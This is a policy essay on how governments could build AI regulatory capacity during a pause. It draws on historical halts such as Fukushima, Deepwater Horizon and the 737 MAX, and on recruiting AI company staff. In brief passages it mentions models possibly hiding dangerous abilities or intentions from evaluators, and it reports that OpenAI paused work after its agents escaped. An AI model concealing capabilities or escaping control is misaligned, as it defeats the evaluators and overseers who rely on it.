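Tests of the models themselves are much less ready. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack in a simulated network, but they have no settled way to show that a model would not hide a dangerous ability from them. Evaluators are closer to the engineers who worked on emergency cooling than to the committee that set radiation limits. The engineers' first small experiment surprised them, even though they at least agreed on what failure would look like.

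Evaluators could invent tests for AI much faster than nuclear engineers invented theirs. The AEC needed more than a decade to build a reactor in which it could simulate an accident, whereas an evaluator can run a model thousands of times in a week and change one condition at a time. It may be harder to learn whether the results predict how a model behaves outside the test. A drug trial measures the outcome in real patients, but most AI evaluations measure behaviour in an artificial setting.

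Rules that limit the probability of a catastrophe would probably take longest to develop. In 1972 the AEC commissioned the first full estimate of the chance of a severe reactor accident. The study was published in 1975, but in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. In the 1980s, estimates of the chance that a core would melt could still be ten times too high or too low. The NRC did not encourage broad use of such estimates until 1995, 23 years after the first study began. Even then it relied mainly on layers of backup equipment. In 1997 it required an extra safety system in a new reactor design although calculations indicated the plant was safe enough without it.

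Lifland and colleagues' fourth option for AI is a cap on the monthly risk of existential catastrophe, and it depends on estimates of this kind. Nuclear engineers could base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, many of which had long records in other industries, but AI assessors have few such records.

A regulator's independence doesn't always last. In May 2025, half a century after Congress separated the NRC from the AEC, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, which the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* describes as the first dismissal of a sitting commissioner in the agency's history.

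## What happened when regulators were rebuilt while the risky activity was stopped?

Governments have several times halted a dangerous activity and changed how they regulated it before letting it resume. The eight halts below are the closest precedents for rebuilding a regulator during an AI pause. In most of them, officials wrote new rules and approved a specific fix before the restart. New staff, training and enforcement procedures usually followed the restart, sometimes by years.

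| Halt | What stopped | Who stopped it | Months | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licences, 1971 | Most new licences | A court ruling, in effect | About 18 | Environmental reviews of each plant |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists, voluntarily | 7 | Provisional safety rules |
| US reactor licences, 1979 | New operating licences | The regulator | 17 | New safety requirements |
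| Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | Deepwater drilling | The Interior Department | 4.5 | New drilling requirements |
| Japan, 2011 | Nearly all power reactors | No single authority | 53 | Approval under new standards, with local consent |
| US reactor waste, 2012 | Final decisions on reactor licences | The regulator, after a court ruling | 24 | A new rule on storing waste |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | US funding for some virus experiments | The White House | 38 | A procedure for reviewing projects |
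| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | All passenger flights | Aviation regulators | 20 in the US | Corrected software and pilot training |

The median is about 19 months. An agency growing by 25% a year would become about 42% larger in that time.

Four of the halts blocked new projects but let existing ones continue. American reactors that already had licences kept running in 1971, 1979 and 2012, and oil production continued in the Gulf of Mexico. The main proposals for an AI pause would likewise leave existing models in use, so these cases give some idea of how much work a regulator would still have during a pause.

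### The Gulf of Mexico, 2010

Until 2010, one agency in the US Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, sold offshore oil leases, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. Deepwater oil production rose by 2,000% between 1985 and 2009, while the number of inspectors in the Gulf hardly changed.

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, and its well leaked oil for 87 days. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling on 30 May. A federal court overturned the ban on 22 June, but the department imposed a second one on 12 July and lifted it on 12 October. The halt lasted 135 days, including 20 when no ban was in force. It affected about 36 rigs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010).

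Officials changed the rules quickly. Nine days into the first ban, they required companies to have outsiders certify their blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. Ten days later, they required detailed plans for a worst-case spill. They published a fuller drilling safety rule two days after the halt ended. They could move this fast partly because a 30-day study had already given them 22 recommendations. The agency's director told Congress that officials were already preparing a second rule, on managing workplace safety, before the explosion (Bromwich (2011), in *BP Recovery Efforts*). The disaster prompted them to finish it.

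Hiring was much slower. Officials hoped to add hundreds of inspectors to the 60 or so who covered about 3,500 rigs and platforms in the Gulf, Petroleum News reported. In the summer of 2010, President Obama asked Congress for an extra $100 million for the agency. By the following spring it had received $10 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Bromwich sees offshore safety progress since Macondo accident*. By the time the halt ended, the agency had moved more than 20 employees from other work to review permits and was still short of inspectors. Eleven months later, the renamed agency published a speech in which Bromwich counted 122 new employees in all and said the agency needed "many more" (BOEMRE, 2011).

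The Gulf had 55 inspectors in April 2010 and 92 in 2016, according to *Reforms*, an account by BSEE, the bureau that took over inspections. Associated Press (2015) reported about 92 a year earlier, so the number had stopped growing. It grew by about 11% a year over the first five years, less than half the 25% a year that seems a reasonable default for a specialist agency. Even after a well-publicised disaster, the agency did not get as many inspectors as it wanted.

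Some drilling remained halted after the ban ended because companies first had to show that they could contain a blowout on the deep seabed. The industry could not do this until mid-February 2011, so for wells that needed containment equipment, the halt lasted closer to nine months than the ban's four and a half. By 2 June, the agency had approved 40 permits for 15 of these wells.

The new requirements also slowed shallow-water drilling, which was not banned. The government issued 12 shallow-water permits in the six months after the explosion, about as many as it used to issue in one month. Killalea (2010), in *Deepwater moratorium is dead*, attributed the bottleneck to the new rules and an apparent shortage of inspectors and other government staff. Some of the delay reflected more careful reviews. But the stricter requirements also meant the regulator needed more reviewers, and it had to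 write the requirements before it could hire those reviewers.

### Reorganising the drilling agency

The Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service on 19 May 2010, before the halt began. The department moved royalty collection into a separate office that October. It did not divide the rest into a leasing bureau and a safety bureau until 1 October 2011, almost a year after the halt ended.

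GAO found that the department met its own timetable, but the reorganisation took considerable staff time. More than 65 employees worked on it in a taskforce, which left them less time for rules and inspections. They worked with a consultant, who had cost about $7 million by November 2011, and identified 49 ways in which the two new bureaus would depend on each other. Of these, 16 needed new policies.

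A new organisation did not guarantee better enforcement. GAO found that the agency's records for 2000 to 2011 had no correction date for about half of all violations, so officials could not tell whether companies had fixed them. Many of the officials surveyed for GAO's *Oil and Gas* said vacancies later led to fewer inspections.

Four years after GAO's first audit, its *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the safety bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no written criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. The bureau had hired consultants in 2012 and 2013 to assess its oversight and develop enforcement tools, but had not acted on the assessment or adopted the tools. In 2015 the bureau reversed one of its own reforms by making environmental compliance staff report to regional managers again instead of to headquarters.

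In July 2026, the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus back into one agency, less than 15 years after separating them. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps the safety regulations in force and royalty collection separate. The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management. It also argues that the 2010 disaster came mainly from failures by companies, so the old agency's structure was not to blame.

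*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists say the merger undoes a central reform. They have some support from the presidential commission on the spill, which concluded that the old agency's focus on revenue and energy development had weakened its safety work. The department's point about blame doesn't settle whether the separation was useful, because a better regulator might prevent an accident that companies would otherwise cause. It is too early to judge the merger's effect, but because one interior secretary had made the separation by order, another could easily reverse it.

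### American reactor licences, 1971 and 1979

The 1971 halt began with a court case over Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant under construction in Maryland. A new law required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental issues in licensing hearings only if someone raised them. According to the NRC's history, the AEC feared that doing more would divert a staff already "all but overwhelmed" by applications.

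On 23 July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the US Atomic Energy Commission had to do its own environmental assessments of nuclear plants. For about a year and a half, the agency issued few new licences, although it let some nearly finished plants run at limited power. Its staff were too busy with the court-ordered reviews to plan better regulation.

Yet the agency's regulatory staff more than tripled by 1975. The ruling probably helped, because the government could not get more plants without more staff. Utilities with finished reactors were losing money while they waited, which gave the industry a reason to support a larger regulator. A pause could put similar pressure on AI companies if it could end only after a properly staffed agency had done certain work.

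The second halt followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The NRC, by then the regulator, stopped granting operating licences to plants that were nearly ready. It began to allow fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, after 11 months. That August it issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to the North Anna plant in Virginia. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors.

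The NRC used the pause to decide what to change. Besides changing operator training and inspection, it began reviewing control rooms and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry. Many of the changes took far longer to carry out than the 17-month pause. The accident still dominated the agency's policy decisions in the first half of the 1980s. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was shut for refuelling when the accident happened, did not get permission to restart until 1985.

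Emergency planning took longest. A new rule required each utility to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant, but the NRC could not force state governments to take part. New York refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to run it. Massachusetts refused over Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC ruled that in such cases it could assess a plan written by the utility, and Seabrook got its licence in 1990. More time during the 1979 pause would not have resolved these disputes, because they were about who had the authority to decide.

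The NRC also benefited from an unplanned slump in new projects. It received no applications to build new plants after 1978, and by the late 1980s it had dealt with most of the plants already under construction. It could then concentrate on the roughly 100 plants in operation. The long slump probably gave the agency more time than the formal halt did.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan is the best example of a government that used a long halt to build a largely new regulator. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan had 54 power reactors at the time, and its nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

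Japan's reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident without an order closing them all. Japanese law required operators to stop each reactor for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident, local governors and the national government would not agree to restart them. The last one stopped in May 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013 because the government feared power shortages, and then the country had no nuclear power for almost two years.

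Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 as an independent commission outside the economy ministry. Senior staff who transferred to it were not supposed to return to the ministries that promoted nuclear power. The main steps took 53 months:

| Step | Date | Months since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator opens | September 2012 | 18 |
| New safety standards take effect | July 2013 | 28 |
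| Regulator absorbs a technical support body | March 2014 | 36 |
| First reactor restarts under the new standards | August 2015 | 53 |

The authority opened with fewer than 500 staff, most of them from the old agency. The merger in 2014 raised that to about 1,000. Like the US Environmental Protection Agency, it grew quickly because it absorbed people who already worked in its field. As a result, many of the people who had overseen Fukushima now worked for the new regulator, under different leaders and a different law.

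The standards required operators to reassess earthquake and tsunami risks, add backup power and prepare for a core meltdown. They applied to old reactors as well as new ones, which the previous rules had generally not done. On the day the standards took effect, utilities applied to restart ten reactors. The authority had expected a review to take about six months, but the first one, for the Sendai plant in southern Japan, took 14 months to reach its main approval. The plant restarted 11 months later.

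By the time reactors restarted, Japan had passed the new law, set up the new organisation, written the standards and hired most of the extra staff. It had time, and a political shock had made a return to the old system almost impossible. It could also maintain its electricity supply by importing more gas and coal, though at great expense. A country that paused AI while its rivals did not might find it harder to wait 53 months.

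The regulator kept working through its caseload long after the first restart. By October 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), published by Nippon.com. That is about 1.4 a year since 2015. Court cases, local politics and the cost of upgrades also delayed restarts, so the regulator is only one cause of the slow pace.

The authority has also refused to let some reactors operate. In 2021 it barred the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest, from operating because of security failures, and it kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because of a possible active fault beneath a reactor at Tsuruga. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 6 returned to service in 2026 after nearly 15 years. In November the plant's owner delayed the next restart there because of a construction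 problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

The 2012 law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with a single extension of up to 20 years. In 2023 parliament weakened this one reform by letting operators exclude time spent shut down for safety reviews and some other causes, so some reactors may now run more than 60 years after they first started.

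### Four narrower halts

The other halts concerned smaller questions, and regulators mostly answered them. The clearest success came after a court ruled in June 2012 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not properly studied what would happen if the United States never opened a permanent store for nuclear waste. That August the NRC stopped making final decisions on reactor licences and renewals, though staff kept reviewing applications. It gave a dedicated team 24 months to write a new environmental study and rule, and the team finished on time. A court upheld the new rule in 2016. The NRC succeeded because it already had the experts, the court had told it what was missing, and the task was to produce a document.

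Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for an equally specific reason. In two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, flight control software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading, and 346 people died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

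In December 2020, a month after American regulators ended the grounding of the 737 MAX, Congress passed a law to reform how the FAA certifies aircraft. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA had fixed the problem it was looking for, but its supervision of Boeing's factories was still too weak. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it spent a pause addressing only the last known failure.

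The other two halts dealt with dangers that had not yet caused a disaster, so they resemble an AI pause more closely. In July 1974, a group of American biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with provisional safety rules in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued full guidelines in June 1976.

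The guidelines matched laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. NIH was able to relax them over the following years because scientists had resumed experiments under precautions and found little sign of harm. The guidelines applied only to government-funded research, though many companies followed them voluntarily. NIH relied on the laboratories' own safety committees instead of building a large staff of inspectors.

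In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. An advisory board took until May 2016 to recommend how to judge such projects. The health department took another 19 months to set up a review procedure, and the funding halt ended in December 2017, after more than three years. Under the procedure, a new committee reviewed only a handful of projects. Later governments did not think the procedure was good enough, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind and called for a stricter policy.

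### What officials finished before the restart

| Halt | Finished during the halt | Finished later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor licences, 1971 | Environmental reviews of the first plants | A separate regulator and much of the new staff |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Provisional safety rules | Full federal guidelines, binding rules for private companies |
| US reactor licences, 1979 | A plan of reform and the first new requirements | Agreement on emergency planning |
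| Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | The first emergency requirements | Most hiring, the agency's division, enforcement procedures |
| Japan, 2011 | A new regulator, new standards, most of the new staff | Reviews of most reactors |
| US reactor waste, 2012 | The new study and rule | A permanent store for the waste |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | A review procedure | Control of privately funded research |
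| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | The software fix and pilot training | A new certification law, better factory checks |

Rules were usually ready first, since a small group of officials can write them without waiting for a budget. In the Gulf, for example, the first new requirements took weeks, but the bureau still lacked adequate enforcement procedures almost six years later. If AI followed the same pattern, a government could end a pause with a licensing rule in place but too few people to apply it.

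It is hard to tell how much of the progress the halts caused. Every case except the two in biology also involved a court defeat or a deadly or very costly accident, which would have forced some reform anyway. Britain reformed its offshore oil regulation without a halt after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The Los Angeles Times reported that Britain imposed no moratorium but examined high-risk sites closely, then transformed its regulations in the early 1990s. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety out of the energy ministry in 1991. The United States, which did halt drilling, separated safety from leasing more quickly but later undid the separation.

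Britain's experience shows that a government can rebuild a regulator while the industry keeps operating. A halt may still have been worthwhile, because it lowered the chance of another disaster in the meantime. It also gave companies a reason to cooperate. Drilling firms had drilled in deep water for decades, but they built equipment to contain a deep blowout only once they could not drill without it.

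### How well do the cases fit AI?

AI regulators would start from a weaker position than the regulators in the eight halts. Each of those halts began with an agency that already had staff, a budget and working relations with the people it oversaw. NIH controlled research only through its funding, but it knew the laboratories well. The AEC had more than 500 regulatory staff in 1971, and even the drilling agency had 55 inspectors in the Gulf. CAISI probably has a few dozen people in total, and it has no power to issue licenses.

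Officials also usually knew what had gone wrong, or found out within months, so they could tell a company what it had to do before resuming. A pause on frontier AI might begin without a known fault, so evaluators would have to decide which failures to look for and then invent tests for them. The biological halts suggest that a government can write useful rules for an uncertain danger, but both halts applied to laboratories that a committee could supervise one project at a time.

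The eight cases are also a biased sample. People remember a halt when it follows a famous disaster or leads to a lasting reform, and investigators write reports that make such halts easy to study. A halt that lapsed without changing anything would leave less of a record, so the sample probably makes halts look more productive than they usually are. It also leaves out activities that governments stopped for good.

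### Do temporary halts become permanent?

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He said a government could do this by banning development openly, repeatedly extending a halt that was meant to be short, or setting rules too strict for anyone to meet.

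Barnett divided past moratoria into those that governments soon lifted, such as the halts on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and those that turned into lasting bans. His examples of lasting bans included the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of embryos.

He expected an AI pause to fall into the second group, for two reasons. Nobody can currently prove that a new AI system is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions, so a government that demanded proof would never be satisfied. The compute overhang would also grow as the pause went on, making governments more reluctant to allow the jump in capabilities that might follow its end.

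In Germany, a short halt became permanent. Days after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors to close for three months while experts reviewed safety. An eighth was already out of service. By the end of June 2011, parliament had voted to keep all eight closed and to shut the other nine by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, slightly late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

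The German halt became permanent for political reasons. The government's reactor safety commission had found no defect that required immediate closure. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. The moratorium gave the government an opportunity to return to a policy that many voters already supported. The case shows that a temporary halt can turn into a ban within months if a majority supports one.

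The nuclear test moratorium fits Barnett's argument less well. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Both countries then carried out some of the largest nuclear explosions in history before the 1963 treaty, which was a separate agreement and allowed underground tests.

All eight halts in the table ended. That is weaker evidence against Barnett than it seems, because the table covers cases in which regulators rebuilt oversight and let the activity resume, so every halt in it had to end. Some also lasted a long time. Barnett listed the gain-of-function halt among those that governments lifted quickly, but it lasted 38 months. Japan's reactors give his argument more support. Owners have permanently closed 21 of the 54, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi. Another 15 are operating again, and the other 18 are neither running nor permanently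 closed after 15 years. No parliament banned those 18, so they come close to his second and third routes.

His example of the third route, American nuclear power, is only partly convincing. Regulation did make plants slower and more expensive to build, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become costly. The NRC licensed dozens of plants after its pause.

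Halts seem to have ended partly because a powerful group, such as airlines, oil companies or utilities, was losing money every month. Human cloning had no comparable industry, which may be why bans on it have lasted. Frontier AI has very large companies and investors behind it, so a pause seems less likely to be extended indefinitely than Barnett's comparison with cloning suggests, at least in countries where those companies have political influence.

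The other condition was a requirement that someone could meet. Boeing could correct its software, and the NRC could finish its study of nuclear waste. A demand that developers prove a model safe would have no such end point, so Barnett's worry is well founded in that case. A government could instead tie the end of a pause to its own preparations, such as a working inspection team and a set of tests that outside experts had checked. But legislators who wanted the pause to continue could then prolong it by refusing to fund the agency. In the Gulf, Congress withheld most of the extra money the agency asked for, but the halt still ended because ending it did not depend on hiring.

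## Would AI company staff move into government during a pause?

An agency can grow much faster by hiring experienced evaluators than by training beginners, but most people with experience building frontier models work for AI companies. A pause might make some of them available, because companies barred from training new models would need fewer people for that work, and regulators could hire those the companies let go.

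Regulators would need only a small share of these people. If 5% of the 1,324 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by early August joined a government, it would gain 66 people, more than UK AISI adds to its technical staff in two years at its average rate.

### Would companies let anyone go?

Most proposed halts would leave companies with plenty of work. Under the simplest rule Lifland and colleagues suggest, companies would use all their computing power to run models for customers. Engineers who train models could instead make existing ones cheaper to run, build products with them, or move to safety research.

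Companies would also want their training teams back when the pause ended. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies repeatedly paying to recruit or retain the same small circle of people. Paying an idle team for a year might cost less than rebuilding it later while competitors bid for the same engineers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August 2026 after its agents' escape, but a company that expects to resume soon has little reason to dismiss anyone. A pause of several years with no fixed end would probably release more people, though governments would have to compete for them with chip designers, trading firms and AI companies in countries outside the pause.

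The people a pause would free up are also not the ones regulators most need. Safety researchers know how to test models for dangerous behaviour, and they seem the most likely to want a public job. But companies would need them even more during a pause, especially if its purpose was to make progress on safety. Engineers who run large training jobs would have less to do. They could help a regulator check training logs and data centres, but many would have to learn how to evaluate a model.

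Shares also affect when people leave. Employees' shares usually vest, meaning that employees own them only after working at the company for a set time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left after four months and that no shares vest there before six. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Most people would wait the extra two months. When a private company lists on a stock exchange, more of its staff can afford to leave because they can sell their shares more easily, though usually only from about six months after the listing.

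### The pay gap

| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, most junior band | £65,000–£75,000 (about $87,000–$101,000) |
| UK AISI, highest band below senior leaders | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| US federal pay scale, top salary in 2025 | $195,200 |
| US federal limit including bonuses | $250,600 |
| Entry-level jobs that Karpf saw at Anthropic | Around $400,000 |
| Median software engineer at AI companies, from Salvador and colleagues | Over $500,000 |

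The British figures come from *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job advertisement for researchers and engineers that closed in September 2026. The top salary of £145,000 has not changed since 2025, so it has fallen after inflation. Almost half of it is a technical allowance. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year in the top band.

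An engineer who left a $500,000-a-year job for two years in government at £145,000 a year would give up about $610,000 before tax. A few people would give up far more. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which no plausible change to civil service pay would match.

Some people accept the loss anyway. The Star reports that many of UK AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads its red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses), chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. These examples show that a government can recruit dozens of such people on a fraction of industry pay, but they are weak evidence that it could recruit hundreds, because the most willing probably came first.

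Rising share prices widen the pay gap, but they also make some employees rich enough to choose a job for reasons other than pay. The Star puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and says it could soon reach $900 billion. At that value, shares worth $100,000 in early 2023 would be worth about $22 million, ignoring dilution by new shares.

### Where the leavers of 2026 went

Coxon resigned because he thought the companies were racing towards systems that might kill everyone. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he had decided to leave the industry. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that senior colleagues publicly endorsed his view of the danger but stayed at Anthropic.

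David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Someone like Robinson would be useful to a regulator because he knows how a company decides what to put in a safety report.

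On 8 October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called on staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He said in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time. He pointed readers to organisations like LawZero, his own nonprofit in Montreal, which is trying to build safer AI and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Those governments are therefore funding an organisation that competes for people their own institutes might hire.

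Joe Benton also chose a nonprofit, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he wanted to show that independent checks are possible. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) appointed a former leader of the AI company xAI as its president. Its new security institute also recruited Jeremy Pelter, a former acting US commerce secretary, whose old department houses CAISSI.

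None of these leavers is known to have joined a regulator. But the sample is small, and journalists write more about dramatic resignations than about engineers who quietly join UK AISI. The institute says it employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. A move to a nonprofit can also add to regulatory capacity. Under Anthropic's June framework, for instance, officials would rely on outside evaluators, and METR could be one of them.

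It is unclear whether a pause would make more people like Coxon and Benton leave. Coxon told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. A pause would relieve that pressure and so remove one reason for quitting. But Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. They would have less reason to fear this if nobody could train the next model.

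### Earlier downturns

The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 gave governments a chance to recruit from a shrinking industry. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks announcements, counted about 165,000 layoffs worldwide in 2022 and 264,000 in 2023. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tried to fill about 1,000 technology vacancies from this group, and in 2023 it raised many technologists' pay by an average of 17%. Even if laid-off workers had filled all of these jobs and the roughly 250 in the separate federal drive for AI specialists, only 0.3% of those laid off would have been hired. The share of laid-off American engineers would have been higher, since the total includes sales staff, recruiters and people in other countries.

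Many of the AI specialists did not stay long, mostly because the government ended their jobs in the staff cuts of 2025.

During and after the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks, grew by 80%, from about 4,500 staff at the end of 2007 to 8,150 three years later. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, grew by only about 8% between fiscal 2007 and 2010. Both agencies could recruit unemployed bankers, so the supply of people can't explain the difference. The FDIC gets its money from charges on banks, while the SEC needed Congress to approve its budget. The FDIC's workload also rose more sharply, as hundreds of banks failed.

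Many of the FDIC's recruits had temporary contracts to deal with failed banks, and by the end of 2015 its staff had fallen to about 6,400. Temporary contracts suited work that would end, but an AI regulator would need its staff most when the pause ended and companies submitted new models.

The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that agencies gained more staff from the private sector, net of departures, when the economy was weak, largely because more regulators left for private jobs during booms. Highly educated regulators tended to have shorter careers in government. If AI is similar, a pause would help agencies keep their staff more than it would help them recruit.

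Better retention would speed up growth moderately. If a pause cut yearly departures from 15% to 5% of staff, the agency in the earlier model would grow from 100 to 500 people in 3.7 years instead of 4.3. The gain could reverse quickly once companies started hiring again.

### Who could a government hire?

US agencies usually require citizenship, which excludes many candidates. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 and found that only about 37% had earned their first degree in the United States, though some of the others have since become citizens. UK AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but it strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which normally requires three years' residence in Britain. American agencies can also use looser arrangements, such as the guest research posts and nonprofit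 collaborations offered in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. CAISI also has an office in San Francisco, so recruits there need not move to Washington.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid for someone who decides whether a company may release a model. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, including shares they have not yet received. They normally also have to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. With five frontier developers, a former OpenAI engineer could still work on the other four. But if an agency hired most of its experts from one company, few of them could examine that company's models in their first year.

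Selling shares to take a government job can be costly too. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded UK AISI, sold an early stake in Anthropic when he joined the government, and told The Star that the choice was "expensive". Share prices might be low during a pause, so recruits who sold would miss any recovery when development resumed. Governments could reduce this loss by letting an independent trustee sell the shares gradually, but the recruit could not safely work on that company until the sales were complete.

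Political vetting can exclude people who are otherwise qualified. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, who left the post three months later. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing new-hire paperwork when the department reversed the decision. *The Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday.

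The Post's sources said officials objected to Burns's time at Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a risk to the military supply chain. The argument for a pause assumes governments would welcome experience like his. We can't tell from one case how many others his removal deterred, and vetting is usually strictest for an agency's leaders. But a candidate from Anthropic would now have good reason to doubt that a job offer was final. ABC News reported in November that the centre had also stopped publishing its research, which would put off scientists who want others to see their work.

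A rough calculation shows how these barriers combine. Suppose that 3,000 people train frontier models in the United States. The other inputs are guesses.

| Case | Leave their company | Leavers who want a government job | Of those, people the government can hire | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 3% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Two-year pause | 15% | 10% | 40% | 18 |
| Two-year pause, higher pay and fewer barriers | 15% | 25% | 70% | 79 |
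| Five-year pause, higher pay and fewer barriers | 40% | 25% | 70% | 210 |

In this example, better pay and fewer barriers more than quadruple the number of recruits from a two-year pause. A government could make those changes without a pause, but fewer people would be leaving AI companies.

CAISSI could not absorb everyone at once. If it has 33 staff, the earlier estimate of training time implies it could take on about 40 experienced recruits a year. At its own cost per post, those recruits would add about $19 million to its yearly budget, nearly twice its current appropriation.

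### Staff who return to industry

People also move from government to the companies. Matt Clifford, who drafted the British government's AI action plan, joined Anthropic a year after leaving his post as a Downing Street adviser, according to AInauten's *Architect of British government's AI strategy joins Anthropic*. A licensing system would encourage more such moves, because companies would want people who know how the regulator makes decisions.

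Researchers disagree about how much this harms regulation. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and three colleagues, examined 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, which suggests they wanted to show potential employers their skill. The study also found signs that some groups had been less aggressive, including lawyers who went to firms that specialise in defending clients against the commission.

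More worryingly, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. AI evaluators seem more like the patent examiners than the lawyers, because they would judge the few companies that could hire them next. A two-year tour of duty makes the problem worse, since recruits know from the start that they will soon need other work.

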